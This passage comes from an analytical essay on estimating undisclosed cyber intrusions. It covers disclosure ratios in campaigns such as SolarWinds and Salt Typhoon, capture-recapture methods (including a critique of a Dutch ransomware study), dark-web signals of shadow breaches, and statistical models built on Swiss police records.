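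This campaign provides rare evidence about detection, which the ratios don't measure. The State Department noticed the spies because it paid for a premium logging service and had written its own alarm, "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual mailbox access in the logs. Few if any of the other victims had bought the service. Microsoft identified the other 21 organizations after the State Department alerted it, so perhaps one victim in 22 would have found the spies without help. Some account holders remained unaware of the break-in even after Microsoft contacted them, because they mistook the warning for spam.

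The review also helps explain why investigators often publish a total without names. Laws and contracts limited what Microsoft could tell the government about its customers without their consent.

### Salt Typhoon

After Salt Typhoon's break-ins at American telephone companies came to light, the number of known victims grew much faster than the list of names.

In early January 2025 the White House counted at least nine victim companies. Lyons reported in The Register that AT&T, Verizon and Lumen had by then confirmed break-ins to the publication. The Wall Street Journal had also named T-Mobile, which disputed the report, and Charter, Consolidated and Windstream, which declined to comment. That made seven named companies for nine known victims, a naming ratio of 78%.

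Officials already had reason to think the campaign was far larger. In December 2024 they had warned hundreds of organizations of a possible compromise, according to Defense One's *Comcast among firms likely hit by China's Salt Typhoon hackers, sources say* (2025). In August 2025 the FBI gave new figures, which news outlets described differently. SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025) says the group had targeted more than 200 American companies, while Nusca (2025), in *'Salt Typhoon' hacking campaign spreads across the globe*, describes hundreds of American companies as affected. Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025) adds that the FBI had told at least 600 organizations that the group had an "interest" in their systems. The 600 is unsuitable as a total because the group may not have broken into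 all of those systems. The 200 is more useful but may include companies that kept the hackers out.

Three companies confirmed a break-in, or 1.5% of a total of 200 victims. They did so to a news outlet, so even this share may overstate how many would have spoken unprompted. About ten companies have now been named as victims or likely victims. People familiar with the investigation told Defense One that American agencies had listed Comcast and the data-centre company Digital Realty as likely victims, and Viasat also appears in later accounts. The share named is therefore about 5%, down from 78% eight months earlier, because the total grew more than twentyfold while only a few more names became public. The share for SolarWinds could have fallen in the same way, since its total of 100 dates from two months after the campaign's exposure.

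The figure of 200 may be too low. One of Defense One's sources said outside lawyers for two major telephone companies had told security staff not to look for the hackers. A company that follows such advice stays off the public list and out of the total. The agencies' lists of victims also didn't always match.

T-Mobile's case is hard to classify. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (August 2026) reported that in 2024, after months of searching, the company's security chief and three colleagues removed Chinese hackers from its network by cutting the cable of a compromised system at a data centre in Washington state. T-Mobile had disputed reports that the group had compromised it, and it seems to have avoided a widespread breach. It certainly suffered an intrusion, and probably a compromise as defined here, but it is hard to say when it disclosed one.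 Counting it as a self-disclosing victim would raise the ratio from 1.5% to 2%.

### Campaigns without a usable ratio

Other well-known operations have a total but no reliable count of the victims that came forward. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had attacked it. The Cyber Safety Review Board says the campaign, known as Operation Aurora, targeted over two dozen companies, while other counts range from about 20 to 34 besides Google. These figures count targets, and there is no settled list of the companies the hackers broke into.

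In 2013 Mandiant reported that a Chinese military unit it called APT1 had broken into 141 organizations, but it didn't name them, so nobody can check which ones had announced a break-in or match an announcement to the right campaign. The same problem affects the roughly 3,000 American companies that the government warned about intrusions in 2013, and those warnings covered criminal hacking as well as espionage. In the Cloud Hopper campaign, Chinese spies broke into firms that run other companies' computer systems and used them to reach those companies. There is no agreed count of how many they reached.

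| Campaign | Total | Named themselves | Named by anyone | Ratio for companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora, 2009–10 | 21 to 35 companies targeted | Google; others unclear | Unclear | None |
| APT1, 2013 report | 141 organizations entered (Mandiant) | Unclear | Unclear | None |
| Government warnings, 2013 | About 3,000 US companies (US government) | Unclear | Unclear | None |
| Cloud Hopper | No agreed total | Unclear | Unclear | None |
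| SolarWinds, 2020 | About 100 companies exploited (White House) | At least 7 to 9 | Up to 24 | 7–9% self-disclosed, up to 24% named |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | 22 organizations entered (Microsoft) | Unclear | At least 3, all government | None |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | More than 200 US companies targeted or entered (FBI) | 3 | About 10 | 1.5% self-disclosed, 5% named |

### Why known campaigns look too visible

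All these campaigns have one thing in common: somebody caught them. Large campaigns are much easier to catch than small ones, because a single alert victim can expose the whole operation, as FireEye and the State Department did. If each of n victims has an independent chance d of detecting the spies and raising the alarm, then

**chance that the campaign comes to light = 1 − (1 − d)^n**

Suppose d is 2%. A campaign with 100 victims then has an 87% chance of coming to light, compared with about 10% for one with five victims and 2% for an intrusion at a single company. Campaigns with known totals are therefore mostly large, and large campaigns are probably also the easiest for victims to admit to. A company that was one of a hundred SolarWinds victims can blame its supplier and point out that Microsoft and the US Treasury were breached too. A chipmaker that finds a spy in its own network has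 no such excuse, and reporters have no victim list that names it.

The kind of victim matters too. All seven companies in the stricter SolarWinds count sell security or technology products. Like F5, they had customers with reason to ask whether they were at risk. Many espionage victims have no such customers. According to CRN's *SolarWinds Hacked From Inside U.S., 100+ Orgs Compromised*, Neuberger said that many of the compromised companies were technology firms, especially suppliers that could be used to gain access to others.

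Incomplete totals also make the ratios too high. Neuberger told reporters that American intelligence agencies largely cannot see into private companies' networks, so the hundred companies are only the ones that investigators found. Victims that nobody found are missing from the total, and they cannot have named themselves. If there were 150 victims, the 24 names would be 16% of them. The one clear error in the other direction comes from counting companies that the spies targeted but never entered. If only half of Salt Typhoon's 200 companies were broken into, and all ten named companies were among them, its naming ratio would be 10%.

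The size of the campaigns also makes the ratios look more precise than they are. Treated as 100 independent decisions, 9 self-disclosures would imply a rate between about 4% and 16%. But victims of one campaign see the same headlines, receive the same government warnings and often get similar legal advice. All ten companies on the *Security firms* page disclosed within seven weeks, three of them on a single day. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with the formula

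**effective number of observations = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

where ρ is the correlation between any two victims' decisions. No one has measured ρ for hacked companies. Even a modest value of 0.1 would reduce 100 victims to about 9 effective observations, and a value of 0.5 would reduce them to 2. However many victims a campaign has, it can never be worth more than 1/ρ observations. One disclosure in nine independent cases is compatible with anything from under 1% to nearly 50%, so SolarWinds alone cannot settle the rate.

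Together, the two campaigns suggest that 5% to 24% of companies caught up in a publicly known espionage campaign are publicly named, so the total number of affected companies is about 4 to 20 times the number named. Counting only companies that named themselves, the range is 1.5% to 9%, and the multiplier is about 11 to 67. Each range rests on two observations with different weaknesses, so the rate for the next campaign could easily fall outside it.

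For espionage in general, both ranges are too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the espionage companies know about belongs to campaigns that become public, where 15% of victims are named, and that only 1% of victims are named in the remaining 70%. The overall disclosure rate is

0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 1% = 5.2%

The multiplier is then about 19, nearly three times the estimate of 6.7 from the exposed campaigns alone. If victims learn of only half of all espionage compromises, the multiplier doubles to about 38.

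## Capture–recapture: estimating hidden cases from overlapping lists

The multiplier method needs a second source complete enough to give a disclosure rate. Capture–recapture can work with lists that are all badly incomplete, because it estimates the missing cases from how much the lists overlap. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably held about a quarter of the fish in the lake. For people or companies, the catches are lists kept by different organizations, and researchers often call the method multiple systems estimation.

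*On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces the idea behind capture–recapture to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in 1661. Quetelet, the statistician who described the dark figure of crime, recommended it for censuses in the 1820s but gave it up after de Keverberg questioned its assumptions, which statisticians still argue about.

### Two lists

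Suppose list A has 20 cases, list B has 12, and 4 are on both. A third of the cases on B are also on A. If being on B makes no difference to the chance of being on A, then A should hold about a third of all cases, so there are about 60. In general, A's share of B's cases equals A's share of the total:

**cases on both ÷ cases on B = cases on A ÷ total**

Rearranging this gives

**total = cases on A × cases on B ÷ cases on both**

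or 20 × 12 ÷ 4 = 60. The lists show 28 different cases, which leaves 32 unseen. The same calculation can give the unseen cases directly:

**unseen = A only × B only ÷ both** = 16 × 8 ÷ 4 = 32

The estimate depends on four assumptions. The population must be closed, meaning both lists draw on the same set of cases. If one list covers 2019 to 2021 and the other 2021 to 2023, only cases from 2021 can match, so the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

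The researcher must also match cases correctly. If a company appears under its own name on one list and a subsidiary's name on the other, the researcher may miss the match. Missing one of four matches raises the estimate from 60 to 80.

The lists must be independent. If the police send victims to a security firm that keeps the other list, the overlap is larger than chance would produce and the estimate is too low. If victims call either the police or the firm but seldom both, the estimate is too high. The odds ratio measures this list dependence. It compares the odds of being on A for cases that are on B with the odds for cases that are not. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher ratio means that the lists tend to share cases. A researcher who knew the ratio could correct the estimate:

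**unseen = odds ratio × A only × B only ÷ both**

The last assumption is that every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list. Suppose spies compromise 200 companies. Forty of the cases are conspicuous and have a 50% chance of appearing on each list, while the other 160 are quiet and have a 5% chance. Each list then holds about 28 cases, and about 10.4 are on both. The estimate is 28 × 28 ÷ 10.4, or about 75, even though the lists are independent within each group. Separate estimates for the two groups would give the correct 40 and 160. But the expected overlap among the quiet cases is only 0.4, so a researcher would most likely find no quiet case that is on both lists and would have to divide by zero.

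Binette and Steorts show that an estimate from two lists is too low when the cases most likely to appear on one list are also the most likely to appear on the other. In one of their examples, the chance of appearing on each list averages 11% but varies widely from case to case. Even with unlimited data, the estimate is only five ninths of the true total. With three or more lists, the estimate can be too high or too low.

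### What a third list adds

Three lists divide the known cases into seven groups: three on a single list, three on exactly two lists and one on all three. Statisticians usually describe these counts with a log-linear model, which builds the logarithm of each expected count from a sum of terms:

**log(expected count) = base + A + B + C + AB + AC + BC**

Each list term applies only to cases on every list it names. The AB term, for example, applies to cases on both A and B, and allows the two lists to depend on each other. Only the base term applies to cases on no list, so the expected number of unseen cases is e^base.

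The seven terms can fit seven counts exactly. But a complete description would need an eighth term, ABC, and there is no eighth count to estimate it from. The usual solution is to set it to zero, which means that the odds ratio between A and B is the same among cases on C as among cases not on C. The unseen cases belong to the group not on C, so making the two ratios equal gives

**unseen = (A only × B only × C only × all three) ÷ (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)**

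A third list therefore lets a researcher estimate dependence between pairs of lists instead of assuming there is none. But the lists contain no information about whether the ABC term is zero. In *Discussion of The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption*, a comment on later work about this problem, Whitehead agrees that no estimate is possible without an assumption the data cannot test.

Researchers often leave out some of the pair terms as well, because simpler models give steadier estimates. They choose among models by comparing scores such as the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Lower scores are better, since the scores fall as the fit improves and rise with extra terms.

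### Ransomware in the Netherlands

Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, applied the method to attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022. They used 434 police reports, 69 cases from the country's leading incident-response firm and 61 Dutch entries from ransomware gangs' leak sites. They matched cases by company name, size and timing, leaving 477 distinct attacks. They classed firms with more than 250 employees as large, those with 51 to 250 as medium and those with 50 or fewer as small.

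| Where the attack appears | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police only | 30 | 48 | 293 |
| Response firm only | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Leak sites only | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Police and response firm | 8 | 13 | 4 |
| Police and leak sites | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Response firm and leak sites | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total seen | 57 | 88 | 332 |

The three-list formula fails on these data. For large firms it estimates zero unseen attacks, because no case appeared only on the response firm's list. For medium firms it divides by zero, and for small firms it estimates about 33,000 unseen attacks. Small counts can produce such results even when the formula's assumptions hold.

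Meurs and colleagues analysed all three company sizes together, so that data on each size could inform the estimates for the others. They compared several models and chose the one with the lowest BIC. In this model, the chance of appearing on each list can vary with company size, and so can the dependence between the response firm's list and the leak sites. The police list and the response firm's list can also depend on each other, but the model includes no direct dependence between the police list and the leak sites.

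The study estimates 138 attacks on large firms and 219 on medium ones, so the lists held 41.4% and 40.2% of them, respectively. It also estimates 2,705 attacks on small firms but calls that figure unreliable. Of the 332 known attacks on small firms, 293 appear only in police records and just 12 appear on more than one list, so a few more matches would change the estimate greatly.

These published totals seem to count the known attacks twice. One of the simpler models in the study's comparison can be worked out by hand. It assumes that, among firms of the same size, the police list is independent of the other two. The response firm and leak sites together recorded 27 attacks on large firms, of which the police knew about 18 and missed 9. At the same rate, the 30 attacks that only the police knew about imply 15 that nobody recorded. Adding the 57 known attacks gives 72, the study's figure for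 this model. The same calculation also reproduces the study's figures of 111 for medium firms and 1,182 for small ones. The figures in the comparison therefore already include the known attacks.

The comparison gives 81, 131 and 2,373 for the chosen model. Meurs and colleagues treat these as numbers of unseen attacks and add the known attacks to them. But fitting the chosen model to the counts above gives about 24, 43 and 2,041 unseen attacks. Adding the known attacks to these estimates gives 80.7, 130.7 and about 2,373, which match the figures in the comparison.

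| | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 57 | 88 | 332 |
| Published total | 138 | 219 | 2,705 |
| Published share known | 41% | 40% | 12% |
| Corrected total | 81 | 131 | 2,373 |
| Corrected share known | 71% | 67% | 14% |

The correction makes ransomware against large firms look much less hidden. Both shares count attacks on any of the three lists, so neither is a police reporting rate. The police had 48 of the attacks on large firms, or 35% of the published total and 59% of the corrected one. The leak sites, the only public list, named 19 large firms, or 24% of the corrected total, although some of the other victims may have become known through the press or their own announcements.

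### The comparison with the national survey

Statistics Netherlands surveys companies about ransomware every year. Among large firms, 4.0% reported an attack in 2021 and 2.3% in 2022, an average of about 3.2%. The published capture–recapture estimate is 1.3% a year, and the corrected one is about 0.8%.

Meurs and colleagues consider the two sources consistent because the survey results fall within their confidence interval of 2.1% to 4.7%. But that interval covers all four years together, while the survey rates are for single years. Dividing it by four gives about 0.5% to 1.2% a year, well below the survey rates. The gap is wider for medium firms, where the corrected estimate is about 0.3% a year and the survey rate is 1.9%.

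The survey may count more kinds of incident. Meurs and colleagues suggest that some respondents include failed attacks or attacks on a supplier that affected them indirectly. The survey also covers only the second half of the period, when attacks may have been more common. About 48% of large victims in the survey said they had told the police, so the 48 attacks in police records would imply about 99 in total. That is much closer to 81 than to the roughly 330 attacks that the survey's victim rate would imply over four years.

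A capture–recapture estimate could also be too low if many victims handled the attack alone and had almost no chance of appearing on any list. If the two methods had agreed, that would have been good evidence that few such victims existed.

### What the large-firm data say about dependence

For large firms, the police list has 48 attacks, the response firm's list has 11 and the leak sites have 19. The two-list formula gives a different total for each pair of lists. The last two columns of the table show how strongly the two lists in each pair would have to depend on each other for the total to be 81, as in the chosen model, or 169, as in a close rival.

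| Pair of lists | On both | Two-list estimate | Odds ratio if total is 81 | Odds ratio if total is 169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police and response firm | 10 | 53 | 8.3 | 32 |
| Response firm and leak sites | 3 | 70 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Police and leak sites | 10 | 91 | 0.7 | 3.3 |

The estimate of 53 must be too low, because the three lists together contain 57 attacks. This is probably because the response firm's clients nearly always went to the police. Police records include 10 of its 11 large clients, compared with 10 of the 19 firms named on leak sites. The firm may have advised clients to report, or companies that hire professional help may be readier to call the police. Either would make the firm's list and the police records overlap more than they would by chance.

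The leak sites list 8 attacks that neither the police nor the response firm had, so the odds ratio between the police and response-firm lists would be at least 2.1 even if no attack were missing from all three lists. A third list can therefore reveal some dependence between the other two without any model.

The rival model adds a link between the police and the leak sites. Its published figure of 169 would give a total of 226 if it counted only unseen attacks, but after the same correction, 169 is itself the total. The two models score almost equally well. The chosen model has the better BIC (1,638.2 against 1,640.7), while the rival has the better AIC (1,570.9 against 1,572.6). Meurs and colleagues attribute the rival's high estimates to the unstable data on small firms.

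The extra link is plausible because gangs publish the names of victims who do not pay, and a company that refuses to pay may also be more willing to involve the police. That would push the odds ratio above one and the total above 91. But a total of 169 would require the response firm's clients to have 32 times the odds of appearing in police records, which is hard to believe on the evidence of 11 clients. These lists seem to support a range of about 80 to 170. The study's confidence interval for the chosen model, about 55 to 123, allows for chance but not for the possibility that the rival model is right.

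### The dispute over modern slavery

The same problems led to a public dispute in Britain. In 2014 the Home Office published an estimate by the statistician Bernard Silverman that the UK had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. The estimate was part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. One version used five lists, from local authorities, police, other government bodies, charities and the public. These lists named 2,744 people, of whom only 221 were on more than one list.

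Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) objected in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that the researchers had used the data to choose which links between lists to include, then calculated the confidence interval as if they had known the right model from the start. The five-list version gave an estimate of 11,313 victims, with an interval of 9,889 to 13,063. When Whitehead and colleagues included all ten links between pairs of lists, the estimate was similar, at 11,233, but the interval was much wider, from 6,155 to 20,761. They also argued that nobody had justified leaving out links among three or more lists, and concluded that the method was unsuitable for counting victims of slavery.

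They pointed to Dutch estimates of trafficking as another warning. One analysis put the number of victims in 2014 at 17,812 (interval 14,026 to 23,874). A later one gave 7,840 (interval 7,040 to 8,450). The intervals do not overlap, so at least one must be badly misleading.

Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. The group included Peter van der Heijden, who worked on both Dutch trafficking estimates, and Maarten Cruyff, who worked on the second. Both later worked on the ransomware study. Silverman's own later work supports part of the criticism. In *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery*, he found that a small proportion of possible models give rather different answers, and that other ways of choosing a model may select one of them.

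Binette and Steorts tested several versions of the method by treating everyone on one list as the whole population and using the other lists to estimate its known size. For example, British local authorities had listed 94 people, 40 of whom also appeared on other lists, so a good method should have estimated about 94 from those 40. Across 11 such tests, the best method's 95% intervals contained the true number about 90% of the time, and the worst method's did so about 60% of the time. The estimates were typically 16% to 41% too low, depending on the method.

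These results are better than the harshest criticism would suggest, but the test is easier than the real problem because everyone in it was already known to at least one organization. Victims who appear on no list may differ from them in ways that no such test can reveal. This is also the main concern when estimating undisclosed espionage.

Policymakers have not abandoned capture–recapture. An article in Policing Insight about a recent review of British estimates ranks it among the best available methods, alongside carefully designed surveys. The article also calls for a new estimate of modern slavery because the legal definition has expanded since 2014.

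### Intervals that allow for dependence

*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to handle the uncertainty without choosing a single model. The researcher states a range of believable odds ratios for each pair of lists, and the method calculates every total that fits both the ranges and the data. It then widens the result to allow for chance.

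They applied it to people who inject drugs in Brussels, using lists from a field survey, drug treatment centres and a crisis shelter, which together contained 306 different people. The survey and shelter lists alone gave an estimate of 272, fewer than the 306 people already known, so those two lists clearly shared more people than independent lists would. Conventional models using all three lists gave estimates from 370 to 880.

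Sun and colleagues thought all the lists were likely to share people, since treatment centres and needle exchanges had supplied the survey's first participants. With odds ratios between 1 and 3, one version of their method gave an interval of 425 to 617. Allowing ratios up to 10 widened it to between 454 and 1,284. Allowing ratios from 0.1 to 10 gave an interval of 306 to 1,254, so it remained possible that everyone was already on at least one list.

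Their simulations also show that picking the model with the best score (the lowest BIC) is risky. Its 95% intervals contained the true number only about 80% of the time, even in the most favourable case.

The wider intervals reflect the uncertainty better, but their width depends on the researcher's judgement. A researcher who allows for a ratio of up to 10 will get a very different upper limit from one who stops at 3. But they are at least disagreeing about something specific, which is how much more likely a case on one list is to be on the other.

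### Trying the method on espionage

No published study appears to have applied capture–recapture to state espionage, but related methods have been used in intelligence work. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (Cheng, Eck and Crawford, 2019) describes how the American embassy in London began estimating German military production from serial numbers in 1943, and cites later work on terrorist plots.

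Lists of espionage victims could come from several sources. Companies name themselves in announcements and securities filings, and governments, security researchers and journalists name others. Longer, private lists include reports from defense contractors, incident-response firms' files and governments' records of the companies they have warned.

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) suggests a way to apply capture–recapture to public data. Zens and Sigman used a single database of 1,562 deadly incidents, which recorded the sources that had reported each one. They sorted the sources into international organizations, governments, charities and the media, and treated each group as a list. They estimated that the database held 53% to 72% of all deadly incidents and that smaller incidents were more likely to be missing.

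A researcher could do the same with a public tracker of state-backed hacking, such as the one kept by the Council on Foreign Relations. For each company, the researcher would record whether the company itself, a government, a security firm or the press had identified it as a victim. But the people who maintain a tracker may stop looking once they have one good source, a problem Zens and Sigman warn of in their own data. The lists then overlap less than they should, which pushes the estimate up.

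Dependence is a bigger obstacle because news of espionage spreads from one source to another. A government warns a company, which hires a response firm and may then have to tell investors. Journalists report the filing, or call the company before it files. The SolarWinds campaign shows how large the effect can be. At most nine companies are known to have disclosed that the spies had broken in. The security firm Netresec independently identified up to 19 companies from internet records, including at least four of the nine. The two-list formula gives at most

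9 × 19 ÷ 4 = 43

companies, when the official count was about 100. To reach 100, the odds ratio would have to be about 4 or more. Dependence is easy to explain here, since Netresec contacted the organizations on its list and three of the four companies disclosed on the day it published. This is one campaign with very short lists, and Netresec had not confirmed every name, but it suggests that a ratio of 5 is a reasonable value to test.

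With the invented lists from earlier, where 16 cases are only on list A, 8 are only on list B and 4 are on both, the results are as follows:

| Odds ratio | Unseen | Total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 44 | 64% |
| 1 | 32 | 60 | 47% |
| 2 | 64 | 92 | 30% |
| 5 | 160 | 188 | 15% |
| 10 | 320 | 348 | 8% |

A ratio below one is also possible, because a response firm's confidentiality agreement may keep its clients out of the news, and a journalist has less reason to investigate a break-in that the company has already announced. With public lists, though, a case that appears on one is mostly more likely to appear on another, so the estimate that assumes independence is better treated as a minimum than as a best guess.

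That minimum is reliable only if the researcher can match victims across the lists, and many reports of espionage don't name them. Fox-IT described NXP only as a European semiconductor company, and Mandiant did not name the 141 organizations in its APT1 report. If the researcher counts an unnamed victim as a new case when it is already on the other list, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. Suppose that two of the eight cases found only on list B are unnamed victims that also appear on list A. Correcting the error raises the overlap from four to six and lowers the estimate of unseen cases, assuming independence, from 32 to 14. Leaving out every unnamed victim avoids these errors, but the remaining lists would cover mainly the kinds of company that get named.

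A government agency could do better with confidential lists. It could match names from contractors' reports, official warnings and response firms' files, then publish only the number of companies in each combination of lists, much as the Dutch study did. The agency would not have to identify any victim, provided it hid or combined very small counts. The lists would still depend on one another, since an official warning often leads a company to hire a response firm, but the agency could record who had told whom and remove cases that were passed from one list to another.

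Even with perfect matching, capture–recapture can't count cases that had no chance of appearing on any list. In the earlier example of 200 compromised companies, adding 300 that nobody detects would leave both lists and their overlap unchanged, so the estimate would still be 75. This matters less for ransomware, because its victims nearly always find out. Every list of espionage victims that relies on someone noticing the intruder has this gap, so at best the method estimates the number of detected compromises.

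A list that does not depend on victims detecting the intrusion would narrow the gap. Investigators could compile one if they gained access to the spies' servers, as the FBI did to those of the Hive ransomware gang. The list would show which companies the spy group had entered, including those that had not noticed. The share of these companies that also appeared on other lists would give a visibility rate for the group.

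## Inferring intrusions that were never reported or never detected

Researchers have also looked for compromises that aren't on any list. They have used offers of stolen data, statistical models that treat the attack and the report as separate events, and the time known cases took to surface. Nearly all of this work concerns ordinary cybercrime, so it may not apply to espionage.

### Stolen data for sale

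Criminals who steal passwords or customer records usually need a buyer. They advertise on the dark web, a part of the internet reachable only with special software, and researchers can read many of the advertisements. An advertisement can appear there even if the victim has not noticed the theft.

Brau, Itkonen and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Web and Capital Markets*, counted weekly offers to sell data from companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange between 2020 and early 2025. The counts came from Cyber Intelligence House, a firm that collects dark-web posts and sells the results to companies worried about their own data. Sellers offered data from more than 75% of the companies at least once in that period, and from more than a fifth of them in a typical week, so a single offer means little.

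The researchers first checked whether offers increase around known breaches. They used 215 disclosed breaches, of which companies first reported 44 in SEC filings and 127 to state attorneys general. Only 59 of the 215 ever appeared in an SEC filing. In the 24 weeks before disclosure, offers were about 36% above the company's usual level, typically peaking 16 weeks before disclosure.

They then looked for surges with no disclosure, which they call shadow breaches. A surge counts as one if weekly offers exceed the company's own average by more than three standard deviations in at least three weeks out of four, and the company discloses no breach within a year of the surge. They found 245 shadow breaches, slightly more than the number of disclosed breaches.

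The 215 disclosed breaches and the 245 surges with no disclosure are not comparable, so they don't show that companies disclose about half of their breaches. The 215 include breaches whose data nobody advertised heavily, and only 81 of them, or 38%, followed a surge that met the definition of a shadow breach. Companies therefore disclosed a breach after 81 of 326 surges (81 + 245), or 25%. If undisclosed breaches cause surges as often as disclosed ones do, there were about 245 ÷ 0.38, or 650, undisclosed breaches. The total number of breaches would then be about 4 times the number disclosed.

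That multiplier is based on the assumption that every shadow breach was real. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that some sellers advertise data that is old or doesn't exist. Many offers are also for "logs", the passwords and active login sessions that malware has collected from infected devices. If the devices belong to a bank's customers, the offer may name the bank even though nobody has entered its network.

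The surges are related to breaches. The sample contains about 1,900 companies over roughly five years, so 245 shadow breaches amount to about 2.6 per 100 firm-years. If surges were unrelated to breaches, about 6 of the 215 disclosed breaches would have followed one by chance, but 81 did. However, 81 would still be far more than chance predicts if all 245 shadow breaches were false alarms, so this comparison can't show how many were. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no undisclosed breaches to about 650, which assumes that all 245 were real and that undisclosed breaches cause surges as often as disclosed ones. If they cause surges less often, the number could be higher.

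Share prices offer some evidence that many shadow breaches were real. In the five weeks after a shadow breach began, the company's shares fell by an average of 3.53% relative to the market. For the 81 disclosed breaches with a surge, shares fell by 5.25% after the surge began and by a statistically insignificant 0.75% after the disclosure. Brau and colleagues conclude that some traders learn of breaches early, which might also explain why Amir, Levi and Livne found such small price falls when companies disclosed attacks. But other bad news could both push down a company's shares and attract criminals.

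The date of the theft is known in one case, when hackers breached the file-transfer service MOVEit and obtained data from 30 of the companies at once. Offers surged around that date. The first companies to disclose the breach took four to five months, and the largest group took more than a year.

Two of the study's five authors work for Cyber Intelligence House, which has an interest in showing that dark-web monitoring finds hidden breaches. The company's software also determines which posts count as offers, using a method that outsiders can't inspect. This matters most for the finding about monitoring. Among companies with either kind of breach, those whose annual reports mentioned cyber monitoring had a 41.9% predicted chance of having disclosed the breach, compared with 14.2% for the rest. If monitoring causes the difference, many shadow breaches went undisclosed because the companies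 never found them. But the SEC's 2023 rule required companies to describe their cybersecurity in annual reports at about the same time as it required them to report incidents, which could produce a similar pattern. The search terms for monitoring, which included "endpoint security", were also so broad that 86% of the companies counted as monitoring. The study presents the result as descriptive, not causal.

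We can learn very little from a shadow-breach count about how often spies get in, mainly because spies rarely sell what they take. A state that steals a chip design wants to use it, and advertising the theft would warn the victim. Spies may sometimes buy passwords that criminals have advertised, but the advertisement wouldn't show who bought them.

### Traces that spies leave by mistake

Spies' own records are better suited to inferring unreported or undetected intrusions. The Hacker News' *GitHub Commit History Exposes 80,409 Espionage Commands From Chinese-Speaking Hackers* (2026) describes a leak of such records through GitHub, a website where programmers store code and its past versions. The leaked commands covered two years of operations against victims in 23 countries.

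Such a leak, like access to the spies' servers, could give a visibility rate for the group, since it can include companies that did not notice the intrusion. An investigator would first have to separate successful commands from failed ones.

The calculation also assumes that this group's victims are as likely to discover an intrusion as other groups' victims. A group that exposes its own commands is probably careless in other ways, and so easier to catch. A visibility rate calculated from a leak therefore probably overstates the rate for espionage as a whole.

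### Separating attacks from reports

Police records contain an attack only if it happened and somebody detected and reported it:

**chance of a record = chance of an attack × chance that an attack is recorded**

If police records show attacks on 0.03% of companies in a month, the true share could be 0.3%, with police hearing of one case in ten, or 30%, with police hearing of one in a thousand. Bellert and colleagues try to distinguish between such possibilities using instrumental variables, which are factors that affect either the chance of an attack or the chance that police hear of it, but not both. In principle, their estimate includes attacks that victims never noticed, because the chance that police hear of an attack depends on detection as well as reporting.

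The study combined police records of cyber incidents at companies in two Swiss cantons, 1,285 in St Gallen from 2016 to 2023 and 360 in Zug from 2016 to 2024, with a database of all registered companies in each canton. Three factors were assumed to affect only the chance of an attack: the period of Covid restrictions and home working, being a retailer, and being an online shop. A second version of the model added company size.

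The model used six other factors to estimate the chance of a record. Two were legal changes: the EU's 2018 reporting rules for critical infrastructure and Switzerland's 2023 data-protection law. The other four were whether a company was a limited company, whether it was listed on a stock exchange, whether it appeared to be only a virtual office, and whether it was registered in another canton. A report in the previous 12 months could also affect both chances in the model.

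| Canton | Recorded per month | Estimated attacks per month, without company size | Estimated attacks per month, with company size |
|---|---|---|---|
| St Gallen | 0.03% | 17.9% (11.3% to 55.6%) | 10.8% (5.7% to 41.5%) |
| Zug | 0.01% | 9.8% (7.0% to 17.2%) | 2.4% (1.4% to 4.4%) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The table follows the draft's results section because the introduction assigns some of these estimates to the wrong canton. The dark rate is above 99.5% in every version, and the multiplier is between about 230 and 1,000.

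Converting the monthly rates to yearly ones gives a rough test of whether they are plausible. If one month's attacks are independent of the next month's, the chance that a company in Zug suffers at least one attack in a year, at 9.8% a month, is

1 − (1 − 0.098)^12 = 71%

The other three estimates imply yearly shares of 25%, 75% and 91%. In the UK government's survey, 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year, many of them fraudulent emails. Even 91% is believable if every such email counts as an attack, but not if only successful intrusions count, since most companies in St Gallen have a single employee. The yearly shares would be lower if attackers kept returning to the same companies. If they attacked exactly the same companies every month, 9.8% a month would also be 9.8% a year.

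A more basic problem is that instrumental variables alone can't show how common attacks are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the police record these shares of companies as victims each month:

| | Other legal forms | Limited companies |
|---|---|---|
| Other businesses | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Retailers | 0.2% | 0.6% |

If being a retailer affects only the chance of an attack, and being a limited company affects only the chance that an attack is recorded, then criminals attack retailers twice as often as other businesses, and attacks on limited companies are three times as likely to reach the police. The attack rates could be 10% for other businesses and 20% for retailers, with 1% of attacks recorded, or 3% for limited companies. They could equally be 1% and 2%, with 10% and 30% recorded. Both sets of rates produce the same table, so more data of this kind would not show which is right.

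Bellert and colleagues get a definite answer by assuming that each chance follows a probit curve, the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution. On this curve, the same step multiplies a small probability by more than a large one. A step of half a standard deviation, for example, raises 0.6% to 2.3%, nearly a fourfold increase, but raises 31% to only 50%. They can therefore infer how common attacks are from how quickly the effect of each further step shrinks.

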